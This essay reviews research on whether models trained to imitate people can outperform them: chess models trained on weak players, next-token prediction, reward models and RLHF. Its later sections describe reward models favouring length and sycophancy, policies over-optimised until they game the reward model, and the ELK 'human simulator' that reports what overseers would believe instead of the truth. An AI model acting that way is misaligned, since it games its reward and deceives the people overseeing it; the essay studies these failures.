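The theorem applies only when errors differ from each other. Zhang and colleagues prove that two kinds of source always meet this condition. One is a single expert who usually gives the best answer but sometimes answers at random, much like Ann in the earlier chess example, whose lapses followed no pattern. The other is a group of experts who each answer perfectly in their own area and guess at random elsewhere, if the test covers at least two areas. A group of players who all overlooked backward knight moves, as Bob did, would fail the condition in every position where that oversight mattered.

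RLHF can have the same effect as low-temperature sampling. The exact solution for RLHF multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(r/β). If the reward r were the logarithm of that old probability, this would raise the old probability to the power 1 + 1/β, which is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of β/(1 + β). With β = 1, that is a temperature of 0.5. RLHF that only made a model more confident in its most likely answers could therefore remove scattered errors even if the raters knew nothing about the subject.

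### A chess model trained on weaker players

To test the theorem, Zhang and colleagues trained language models with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free chess site. They started with about a billion games from 2023 and, for each model, removed all games by players above a certain rating. The models learned to predict the text of a game one character at a time. Their training data did not include the rules, the players' ratings or any depiction of the board. The researchers then had each model play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish, counting a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

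| Highest rating in the training games | Rating reached at temperature 0.001 | Better than every source? |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | about 1450 to 1500 | Yes |
| 1300 | about 1500 | Yes |
| 1500 | not above 1500 | No |

Under the standard Elo formula, a 450-point lead gives an expected score of about 93%, so the model trained on the weakest players should easily beat the best of those players. The advantage disappeared at a temperature of 1, as the theorem predicts.

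Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. In games against the weakest Stockfish level, lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning from 37.8% to only 40% on average, but by more than five percentage points in some positions. The model chose the move Stockfish rated best 30% of the time instead of 23%. This fits the error-based explanation, since weak players often play sensibly until they blunder at a critical moment, and different players make different blunders.

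Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model capped at 1500 failed because the players it learned from were too similar. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may be a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 is not a noisy version of one rated 2000. They found that people's moves in the same position varied less as the cap rose, but they could measure this only in positions that came up more than a hundred times, which excludes most of the middle of the game. If so small a network can play only so well without a board, that would also explain why models with different caps stopped at about the same level.

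That level is not high. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) gives the average Lichess rating as 1525, with a tenth of players above 2000. In the experiment, a model outplayed everyone it learned from, but only when all of them were below average. Zhang and colleagues write that low temperatures only remove errors, so their results give no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

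They also tested language models on questions about Wikipedia passages and found that lower temperatures improved the answers. This extends the finding about errors to ordinary language, but it doesn't show that the models outperformed the people who wrote their training text, because the experiment didn't measure how well those people would have answered.

An appendix to *Transcendence* mentions another way to exceed the training data, which resembles Shlomi's idea of starting a chess file with a win for White. The Decision Transformer, an earlier model, learned from sequences of actions labelled with the result they achieved. Its designers could then ask for a better result than any in the data, and the model sometimes achieved one. Zhang and colleagues call this promising but did not test it in chess. In their models' training data, each game's result came only after the last move, so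 it could not serve as such a label.

### Selecting and combining expertise

Some people know much more about a subject than others, and those who know less often share the same misconceptions. A majority vote would then favour the misconception. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the removal of scattered errors "skill denoising" and describes two other ways an imitator can do better than its sources. In "skill selection", the model gives the answer of whoever knows the subject. In "skill generalisation", it combines what different people know to answer a question that none of them could.

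The team tested all three on a network of facts that copied the structure of Wikidata, a public database, but used fictional names so that a model could not already know the answers. They simulated experts who each believed some true facts and some false ones, had them write paragraphs of simple sentences, and trained models on the text. A model got a question right if it completed a sentence such as "The occupation of [a fictional person] is" with the true answer.

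In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random share of the facts and held its own false belief about each of the rest. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, the trained model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly if it always gave its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. The number of experts mattered because the true answer needs more votes than any single false answer. With five experts who each know a fifth of the facts, typically one gives the true answer to a question, and each false answer may also get one vote. With 100 experts, about 20 give the true answer, while the false answers are spread out and few get more than a handful of votes.

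Selection requires people to write more about what they know. Suppose that half of all questions are about law and half about medicine. A lawyer answers 90% of the legal questions correctly and 20% of the medical ones, and a doctor does the reverse, so each averages 55%. If each writes 90% of the answers in their own field and the other writes the rest, a model that samples from its predictions is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 83%, of the time. It beats both people overall without any change in temperature. The earlier proof that this is impossible doesn't apply, because it assumed that each expert was equally likely to answer every question. On legal questions alone, the lawyer is still more accurate than the model, at 90% compared with 83%.

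Abreu and colleagues prove a condition for the case of two experts. On average over the test questions, the expert who is better at a question must also be the one more likely to have written about it. In their experiment, they divided the facts into 5,000 areas and varied how strictly the experts kept to areas they knew. With enough experts who mostly kept to those areas, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about areas they did not know. How closely real authors keep to their subjects presumably varies a lot, for example between medical journals and arguments on social media.

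The test of generalisation used questions that join two facts, such as the occupation of someone's mother. One expert knew who the mother was and another knew her occupation, so neither could have answered alone. The training text included single facts and up to 80,000 joined facts that a single expert knew, so the model could learn what such questions mean. A model with a billion parameters, trained on the single facts and all 80,000 joined facts, correctly answered 34% of the questions that required facts from two experts. Simple shortcuts, such as guessing the most common occupation, would have got 20% right. Phrasing the single facts in more varied ways raised the model's score to 37%.

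The model did much better, at over 60%, when it first wrote down the intermediate fact than when it had to join the facts silently, though it knew nearly all of the single facts in both cases. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing out the steps turns generalisation into selection, because each step is then a fact that some expert wrote. The result also bears on Christiano's question about whether models think in order to predict or by predicting, since much of the ability, at least here, came from writing out steps.

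These experiments establish that an imitator can outperform each of its sources, sometimes by a wide margin, on questions whose answers the sources collectively supplied, either whole or in two parts. They don't establish that an imitator can solve a kind of problem that no source could solve, by a method that none of them used. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't capture "skill discovery" and leave it to later work. The FAR AI commenter's point doesn't require skill discovery if "superhuman" means better than any one author across many subjects. In some fields, removing the best experts' scattered errors may be enough for a model to surpass them at their own work, but in others it would have to discover something new.

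### Predicting text better than people do

None of this shows whether predicting people *well* requires being smarter than them, which was the commenter's premise. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compares models with people at predicting text. Sixty people read passages from the web and guessed each next token before seeing it. They were right on 29% of 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3, the largest model tested, was right 56% of the time. GPT-Neo-125M, a tiny model even by 2022 standards, beat every participant.

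Practice hardly helped the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours. Their accuracy stayed between 26% and 32%. Unfamiliarity with tokens may explain part of the gap between people and models, which shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens. But that filter may also have removed rare names, which models predict much better than people do.

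Models are trained to do more than choose the most likely token. In a fairer comparison, 54 people saw a passage with two possible next tokens, the real one and one from a small model, GPT-2, and judged how likely each was. The loss that a person would have as a language model, estimated from these answers, was higher than GPT-2's. People had only eleven levels of confidence to choose from, and some found the scoring confusing, so the results may reflect difficulty with probabilities as much as grasp of language.

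An earlier estimate had people predicting text better than GPT-3, with a perplexity of about 12 against 20.5. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, and a perplexity of 12 is the same uncertainty as choosing among 12 equally likely words. Shlegeris and colleagues rejected the comparison because its figure for people came from extending a curve far beyond the models used to fit it. Their own experiments support Ward A's guess that even GPT-2 was better than people at predicting most text.

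Small models could predict text better than people while writing it much worse. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that writing coherently takes only one reasonable continuation, while predicting well means allowing for every plausible one, including details whose absence no reader would notice. Broad knowledge also helps with prediction, and a model can store more of it than a person. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) makes the same point about knowledge and adds that a model could predict text better than people and still be bad at planning.

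The result undermines any simple link between prediction and intelligence. People of roughly the same ability as the writers predicted their words poorly, so being able to write as well as someone isn't enough to predict what they will write. But the tiny model that predicted the text better than these people was not more intelligent than the writers in any ordinary sense. A model can surpass people at predicting text long before it matches them at most of the things they write about. The last and hardest reductions in loss may still require greater ability than the writers had, as Yudkowsky's examples suggest.

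### Predicting chess players of different strengths

In chess, researchers can measure a program's skill separately from how well it predicts people. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested programs on about half a million positions for each of nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900. Stockfish plays far better than any human, but it chose the human's move at most 41% of the time. Leela, which learned by playing against itself, reached 46%.

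Weakening the chess programs did not make them better models of weak players. The usual way to weaken Stockfish is to limit how many moves ahead it searches. Every version tested still matched strong players' moves more often than weak players' moves, and the strongest version generally predicted even weak players best. The weakened programs lost as often as a weak player might, but they made different mistakes.

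The researchers then built Maia, a set of nine networks with much the same design as Leela's. Each learned to predict the next move from 12 million human games in one rating band. Each was most accurate on players near its own band, matching 51% to 53% of their moves. Leela can go from random play to a superhuman rating of 3000 in 12 million games when it is trained to win. The Maia networks, trained to predict human moves instead, predicted people better than Leela did but played far worse.

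Maia's strength relative to the people it imitated depended on how good they were. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) report in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that at low temperatures the weakest Maia models seemed to outplay the people they learned from, probably because averaging removed individual players' mistakes. The strongest model, which learned from players rated 1900 to 1999, fell hundreds of rating points short of them in all but the fastest games. *Transcendence* found the same pattern, with a low temperature lifting models above the weak players they were trained on but helping less when those players were better. The strongest Maia model is also, in a sense, a counterexample to the premise that a model must be smarter than the humans it models, because it predicted these players better than any stronger program in the comparison but was worse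 at chess than they were.

Maia still got nearly half of human players' moves wrong, perhaps partly because it was too weak. It chooses moves without looking ahead, while good players think ahead. Jacob and colleagues gave the Maia models a search that favours good moves but penalises departures from the network's prediction of what a human would play. The objective has the same form as in RLHF, with an estimated chance of winning in place of the reward, although it measures the divergence in the opposite direction. They did the same in Go with a network trained on professional games.

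| Whose moves the model predicts | No search (% matched) | Search with the best penalty | Search with the weakest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess players rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 47.4 |
| Chess players rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess players rated 1900 | 53.2 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

A moderate amount of search improved both skill and prediction. Some versions won more than 90% of their games against the same network without search and still matched more human moves than it did. Prediction improved very little for players rated 1100 and most for the strongest chess players, who presumably plan the most. With a weak penalty, the search moved too far towards the best moves it could find and matched human play less well. This probably helps explain why McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that adding search to Maia lowered its accuracy by 5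 to 10 percentage points.

This is the best evidence in these studies that greater skill can make a program better at predicting people. But the model had been much weaker than the players whose moves it predicted, so the added skill mostly reduced that gap. Jacob and colleagues did not test their program against people, so they could not say whether it ended up stronger or weaker than them. Their results suggest that predicting strong players takes something close to those players' skill, but do not suggest that it takes more. The gains in prediction were about one move in a hundred. The team obtained similar results in Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, where search made an imitator much stronger without making it a worse predictor.

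Information about the person being predicted also improves predictions. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a single network that receives both chess players' ratings and adjusts its predictions to them. It predicted moves better than the original Maia models for almost every combination of ratings. Like its predecessors, it predicted good moves better than bad ones, because people choose good moves more consistently. People often blunder at random, so some of the remaining loss on bad moves is entropy that a better model could not remove.

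### Predicting people who make mistakes

Current language models are often bad at reproducing another person's errors on purpose, even in subjects where they outperform that person. Yudkowsky assumed in his comparison with an actress that a sufficiently able mind could do this.

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict how people gamble. A typical problem might offer $4 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. The gamble has the higher expected value, at $5, but a cautious person may prefer the $4. The researchers took nearly 10,000 problems from a large study of such choices and asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, what people had chosen.

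When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the option of higher expected value, while people's actual choices correlated with that option at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions were still useful, correlating at 0.61 with the real choices, but the model mostly predicted what people should have done. More capable models generally predicted more rational choices. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to the human choices.

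People's departures from expected value were not especially hard to predict. In earlier research, simple machine-learning models had predicted them for the same choices, and a language model fine-tuned on those choices did about as well. The chatbots could do the arithmetic but evidently lacked a good model of people's errors. Liu and colleagues suggest that editing may be partly to blame, because revision removes writers' mistakes from books and articles. If so, a model that predicts published text accurately may learn how people write about decisions without learning how they make them.

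The models were much better at the reverse task of inferring what someone wants from their choices. The researchers described 47 choices between sets of sweets or electric shocks and asked which ones revealed a stronger preference for a certain item. For the sweets, GPT-4o's ranking had a 0.97 correlation with people's. People doing this task assume that others choose rationally, and GPT-4o's answers reflected the same assumption. It therefore predicted people's judgments about each other very well, even though it predicted their behaviour poorly. Raters also make judgments, so a model that is wrong about how people act may still predict raters well.

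Models differ in how they depart from human choices, and greater ability can make a model more or less like people depending on the task. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) describes a gambling task in which some GPT models and Gemini avoided risk more than people did, while Claude and DeepSeek sought it out. In a January 2026 working paper, Bini and Jin report that larger and more advanced models answered more like people on questions about preferences. On questions about beliefs, where there is a correct way to reason, the advanced models frequently gave the rational answer where people tend not to.

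Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, had more than 20 language models judge the difficulty of exam questions and compared their judgments with real students' results. The models saw the correct answers, so they did not have to solve the questions. Each model received a score for how well its ranking of the questions by difficulty matched the ranking from the students' results, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean the rankings were unrelated.

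| Model | Medical licensing exam | SAT mathematics | Average of four exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

Li and colleagues conclude that scale doesn't reliably help a model judge what others find hard, and that being good at a subject can get in the way. The results varied by exam. In medicine, where the questions demand a lot of knowledge, GPT-5 judged difficulty best of all the models, but in school mathematics it did worse than GPT-3.5. Perhaps ability helps a model see why a question is hard until nearly every question becomes easy for it, though two exams are not enough to establish this.

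The researchers also told the models to imagine being weak, average or strong students. Averaging the resulting judgments raised GPT-5's overall score from 0.34 to 0.47, so it had some knowledge of students' difficulties that the plain question did not bring out. But when models had to answer questions as weak students, they often still answered correctly. *StudentSim* (2026) calls this the "competence paradox". A capable model playing a struggling student tends to produce fluent but unreliable imitations, because its habits of reasoning well and being helpful override the instructions.

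These habits come partly from post-training, so the experiments are an imperfect test of the commenter's premise. A base model has no instruction to be helpful, and it may predict a weak student's next sentence better than a chatbot can play the student. *SWIM* (2026), a study of simulated school essays, tried further training on students' own work, which brings a chatbot closer to the base model's task. It found that chatbots given only instructions faked poor writing with spelling mistakes and missing capitals, and wrote much simpler sentences than real students did. Models trained on real essays got the sentence structure right but wrote too correctly. When they imitated weak writers, they made grammatical errors at a rate 84% below the real one, compared with 5% below when they imitated strong writers.

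It is easier for a model to make errors than to make the errors people make. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some models produced a wide variety of faulty programs, but not all of the faults reflected misunderstandings that students have. Other models produced a narrower range of errors that was closer to the distribution of real student errors. Variety alone would do little to lower the training loss.

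*PS²* (2026) instead trains a language model on wrong solutions, some based on misunderstood concepts and others on slips in procedure, until it writes coherent answers at a low level of ability. That model is the reference point for simulating weak students. In Kulveit's terms, this is closer to emulating the process behind the errors than to understanding it from above. However, the wrong solutions come from another model's instructions and not from real students, so the result depends on how well those instructions describe how students go wrong.

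## Experiments on reward models and the raters they predict

A reward model only has to choose between finished answers, whereas a model playing a struggling student has to write the student's mistakes word by word. What the reward model has to know depends on what the raters judge by. If they like a tidy layout, it has to recognise one, and if they check the arithmetic, it has to recognise correct arithmetic, or at least some feature that usually comes with it.

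### How well reward models predict raters

Some of the first large reward models predicted raters' choices about as well as other raters would have. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models on about 64,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, then tested them on summaries of news articles, which the training comparisons did not include. The 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed with the raters 66.5% of the time, while two raters agreed with each other 66.9% of the time.

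*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and reports similar figures for a much wider range of requests. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters. Its reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters whose comparisons were in the training data, and 69.6% of those made by other raters. The raters who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time.

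By learning what most raters prefer, a reward model can predict their choices better than any one rater can. Suppose each rater independently prefers answer A with probability p, where p is above one half. Two raters then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is how often one rater's choice correctly predicts another's. A predictor that always names A is right with probability p. At p = 0.8, the raters agree 68% of the time and the predictor is right 80% of the time.

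InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. How far a reward model can exceed that rate depends on how their disagreement is spread across comparisons. If every comparison split the raters in the same proportion, a perfect reward model would be right 84% of the time. If they were unanimous on some comparisons and chose at random on the rest, it would be right only 73% of the time. In both cases, the remaining errors come from entropy in the raters' choices, like the entropy in Ann's lapses at chess.

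*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences between AI-generated graphic designs, estimates this limit from the votes of five raters on each pair. A rater picked at random sided with the majority 74.1% of the time. A model that was always right when the panel clearly favoured one design, and guessed when the panel was split, would score 76.7%. These figures imply that the panel split three to two on nearly half the pairs. *TASTE* treats any accuracy above 78% as a probable sign that test answers have leaked into the training data.

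Raters who take more care don't necessarily agree with each other much more often. *GDPval* (2025) tests models on tasks from real occupations, and its expert graders spent more than an hour on each comparison. They agreed with each other 71% of the time, and a model trained to imitate their grading agreed with them 66% of the time.

The gap between people and reward models can be wider when the comparisons are clearer. *IsoVRBench* (2026) uses pairs of videos that differ in a controlled way, such as by reusing frames in one of them. People scored between 84% and 100%, depending on the kind of change, and beat the best of nine reward models on every kind, though sometimes only narrowly. When people compared clips from three trained video generators, they agreed only 59.4% of the time. So 70% accuracy could be excellent or poor, depending on the pairs.

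Reward models also differ widely in accuracy. *DualEval* (2026) tested two of them on votes that had a clear winner. A proprietary model predicted the winner in 87.5% of mathematical comparisons and 73.9% of coding comparisons, while a public one was right in 70.8% and 57.3%. Mathematics was the easiest subject for both, perhaps because people disagree less about answers that are plainly right or wrong.

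A reward model fitted to one group of people may predict another group poorly. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared reward models' scores with rankings from a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. The average Kendall correlation was 0.29, so about 65% of pairs were in the same order in both rankings. The visitors saw pictures and could answer according to personal taste, so some of the mismatch has causes other than poor modelling of people.

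RLHF does not literally require a reward model to be smarter than the raters whose choices it predicts. InstructGPT's reward model, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters, predicted its raters' choices about as well as a fellow rater would have. The raters were surely more capable than the model at most intellectual tasks, and 17 of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves had a university degree.

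### Why a small reward model could train a large policy

Partly for practical reasons, OpenAI used that one reward model to train InstructGPT policies of every size, up to 175 billion parameters. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss, but their training was less stable, and running them during reinforcement learning would have taken far more computing power. In early experiments, reward models with 6 billion parameters also led to policies as strong as those trained with the larger ones.

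A small reward model can be enough because the policy supplies the answers. The reward model can reward the answer "No, 1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13" without finding the factors itself. It may not even have to multiply them, if it has learned that raters usually prefer answers that show their working. Reinforcement learning also combines many judgements, so the reward model's random errors largely cancel out while its correct judgements all push the policy the same way.

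Stiennon and colleagues found that small reward models could detect fine differences between summaries. Raters made minimal edits to improve some summaries. A reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and one with 1.3 billion parameters did so 79.4% of the time. A second group of people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wrong person performed the action, the larger model scored the original summary higher 97.2% of the time. Summaries are unusually easy to check in this way because the post being summarised contains all the facts.

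A model that can predict what people write does not necessarily predict what raters prefer. Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to imitate human summaries, then scored summaries by the probability it assigned to them. On pairs written by policies trained with RLHF, this score agreed with the raters no more than half the time, and larger models did not reliably do better. Reward models agreed with the raters on 62% of the same kind of pairs. By then, the raters preferred the larger policy's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time, even after an adjustment for length, so the summary a person was more likely to write was no longer more likely to be the better one.

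*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) examines what a reward model responds to by breaking its internal activity into separate features and asking GPT-4o to describe the text that activates each one. One feature that raises the score responds to structured text about calculation, programming or mathematical reasoning, and another to ethical themes such as privacy and respect. These descriptions are consistent with a model that recognises what competent work looks like, but they don't show whether it can distinguish a correct calculation from an incorrect one that looks competent.

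### What optimisation does with a majority of 70%

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a policy can become more reliable than the raters who trained it. Suppose that on questions like whether 1,001 is prime, raters pick the right answer 70% of the time. The best-fitting scores then put the right answer ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If raters instead pick a confident wrong answer 70% of the time, the scores put that answer ahead by the same amount.

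The exact solution for RLHF then gives the policy's answers. The table is for a reference model that was right 30% of the time, and β again sets the penalty for moving away from that model.

| Price β | Policy is right if 70% of choices favour the right answer | Policy is right if 70% favour the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 0.6% |

With the lowest KL penalty, the policy is right 97% of the time, although no rater judged correctly more than 70% of the time. As with low-temperature sampling, the raters' scattered errors disappear, but the policy repeats their common mistakes almost every time.

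The example assumes that every rater is right 70% of the time. If seven raters in ten always know the answer and the other three never do, the reward gap is the same, but the policy surpasses only those three. The comparisons don't distinguish these cases unless developers record who made each choice.

### What larger reward models do better

Larger reward models are better at recognising correct answers, but that doesn't mean they are better at predicting people. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They treated the answer with more net votes in each pair as the preferred one. They then tracked the models' losses on three kinds of test.

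Models of every size improved steadily with more training data on pairs in which one answer contained a planted error or missed the point of the question. On pairs with a checkable answer, the smallest model did not improve on any test, the 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on some tests and got worse on harder ones, and the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of them. On pairs labelled by human or AI preference, none of the models improved with more data, and the two larger ones did about equally well.

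Only the preference tests directly measure how well the reward model predicts a rater, because they compare it with someone's choice, while the checkable tests compare it with the truth. Wang, Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on about 800,000 ordinary preference comparisons, and the results show the same contrast.

| What the reward model had to pick | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
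|---|---|---|
| The answer that visitors to Chatbot Arena voted for | 66.8% | 68.9% |
| The correct answer in MMLU-Pro (knowledge from many subjects) | 70.3% | 79.3% |
| The correct answer in GPQA (difficult science questions) | 57.6% | 63.8% |
| The correct answer in MATH (competition problems) | 80.2% | 83.0% |
| The working program in MBPP-Plus | 76.8% | 82.4% |

A model ten times the size scored two percentage points higher on visitors' votes and nine points higher on questions of knowledge. Much of the remaining loss on the votes may be entropy, since people choosing between chatbots' answers have different tastes and don't always choose carefully. Some of it must have another cause, because the researchers also found that their larger models lost points on the preference tests for giving less weight to style. After they adjusted for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model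 did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of those tests.

The models also generalized surprisingly well from the votes they were trained on. In an earlier experiment, a model trained only on votes from Stack Exchange's mathematics board predicted Chatbot Arena votes as well as one trained on votes from all the boards, with both about 63% accurate. Its knowledge of mathematicians' preferences evidently carried over to other people and subjects.

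A reward model's size matters more once the policy starts writing answers unlike those in the reward model's training comparisons. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA used a reward model with 72 billion parameters to train policies with 8 billion and 14 billion, whereas InstructGPT's reward model was smaller than its policy. NVIDIA had compared reward models of four sizes on RewardBench, a standard test, and accuracy rose from 92.0% at 7 billion parameters to 95.2% at 72 billion. The smaller models' scores depended more on an answer's style and less on its overall quality.

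The difference was greater in reinforcement learning than on the test. A policy trained against the smallest reward model raised its score by writing longer answers, while the length of answers stayed fairly stable for a policy trained against the largest. The policy trained against the largest also scored about three percentage points higher on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Wang, Lee and colleagues report that larger reward models handled unfamiliar answers from the policy better. They also report that unfamiliar prompts could make training collapse, so as a precaution they used only prompts from the reward model's own training data.

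With the smallest reward model, three safeguards, including a penalty for moving away from the reference model, extended stable training from 350 steps to 950. The policy's score on Arena-Hard, a test of chat answers judged by an AI, rose from 46.6 to 50.8, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 52.6% to 51.2%. That drop is small enough to be noise, but nearly three times as much training against this reward model evidently did not improve the policy's mathematics. With the largest reward model, training was stable without these safeguards.

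The team also left mathematics out of RLHF. In early experiments, including it had lowered the score on AIME 2025 by 2%, so they later rewarded mathematics using a program that checked the answers. RLHF without any mathematical prompts still improved the models' mathematics and programming. Wang, Lee and colleagues attribute this to shorter and less repetitive reasoning, which more often fits within the limit on an answer's length. The gain looks like elicitation, meaning that the raters' preferences taught the models no new mathematics but helped them use what they already knew.

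Models optimised for reasoning weren't necessarily better at predicting raters. The team built reward models on Qwen3, a newer model family optimised for reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 91.7% on RewardBench, while a reward model built on an older model without this focus scored 93.2%. With Qwen3's thinking mode switched on, accuracy fell to 46.4%. Because that is worse than guessing, the training was probably a poor fit for that mode, and the result is weak evidence about what a reasoning model can know about people.

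More accurate reward models don't always produce better policies either. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that moderately accurate reward models trained better language models than highly accurate ones did on questions that called for relevant, factual and complete answers. Their reward models used Longformer, a small and fairly old design, so the result may not hold for current reward models. NVIDIA's team reported that reward models with poor RewardBench scores usually produced poor policies, but that the highest-scoring reward model didn't always produce the best policy.

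### Biases of raters and biases of reward models

The best-documented bias is towards long answers, and reward models can have it more strongly than raters do. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model of Stiennon and colleagues preferred it only 62.6% of the time, so the model was predicting people badly in this case.

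Wang, Lin and colleagues observed how such a bias develops. Early in training, their model was right on 82% of the pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. Its choices depended on length more than people's choices did. Better modelling of raters reduces this kind of bias. With further training and greater size, the model depended less on length and learned to predict when people prefer the shorter answer, without getting worse on the other pairs.

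According to *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, reward models often give more weight to an answer's length, or to its agreement with the user, than to its factual correctness. The paper attributes much of this to the raters, who may lack the time or knowledge to judge the facts. A reward model that predicted these raters perfectly would reproduce all their preferences, including these biases, so RLHF can raise approval without raising correctness.

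Too much optimisation against a reward model can also lower raters' approval. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early reward model with progressively weaker penalties for diverging from the reference model. As the penalties weakened, the raters liked the summaries more at first and then less, while the approval predicted by the reward model kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

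### Why choices don't reveal values by themselves

Removing a rater's mistakes from a reward model requires knowing which choices are mistakes, and the choices don't show this. A common way to represent the problem adds a number c for the rater's reliability to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(c · (r(a) − r(b)))

If c is large, the rater nearly always picks the answer that is better by their own values. If c is zero, the rater picks at random. If c is negative, the rater tends to pick the worse answer, as people do when they share a misconception. Suppose again that 70% of choices favour a. This fixes only the product of c and the difference in reward, at 0.85. Answer a could be better by 0.85 (if c = 1), better by 1.69 (if c = 0.5) or worse by 0.85 (if c = −1). All three explanations predict the same choices, so we can't find out which is right by collecting more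 choices.

Paul Christiano described the general problem in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a complete record of what a person would do in every situation. Even then, he argued, nobody knows how to work out what the person wants, because that requires a model of their mistakes. A perfect model of human behaviour would include the mistakes and perform only as well as a human. To do better, a system has to separate the mistakes from the values.

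Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann put this into mathematical form in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe behaviour as the output of a planner, which turns a reward function into actions. The same behaviour might come from a perfect planner rewarded for doing exactly what the person does, a planner that always does the worst possible thing by the opposite reward, or a planner that ignores rewards and just acts that way. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit equally well, doesn't help here because the absurd explanations are about as simple as any.

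RLHF avoids the problem by assuming, through the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, that raters prefer better answers more often than not and that their mistakes are random. If this is true, optimisation can produce a policy that outperforms the raters, as in the middle column of the 70% example. Otherwise, predicting the raters better reproduces their errors more faithfully.

Raters' preferences can also depend on what they believe the model can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who expects the trained car to drive perfectly will prefer the short road, and one who expects it to swerve will prefer the long one, though both want the same thing. A reward model that treats these choices as evidence only of what raters value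 may teach a car that swerves to take the cliff road. In a study with human participants, changing people's beliefs about what the agent could do significantly changed their preferences.

### Reporting what is true or what a rater would believe

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes a situation in which greater skill at modelling people does harm. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's cameras will show, and people train another part of it, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. These people can supply training answers only for situations they understand. A thief might fool them by placing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, even though the AI's own predictions account for the trick.

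This training could produce a reporter that translates the AI's knowledge into an answer, and so reports that the diamond has gone. It could also produce one that predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe and gives that as its answer, and so reports that the diamond is safe. The report calls the first the direct translator and the second the human simulator. They give identical answers wherever the people are right, but if the people made even a few systematic mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator fits those answers better.

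Suppose raters pick the correct answer in 90% of comparisons and pick a convincing error in the other 10%. A reward model that has learned only that correct answers usually win has a loss of at least 0.33 nats per comparison. One that has also learned which errors convince raters can reduce its loss to zero by scoring those errors above the correct answers. The first model predicts the raters less accurately but gives the policy a better reward, because it treats the raters' mistakes as noise.

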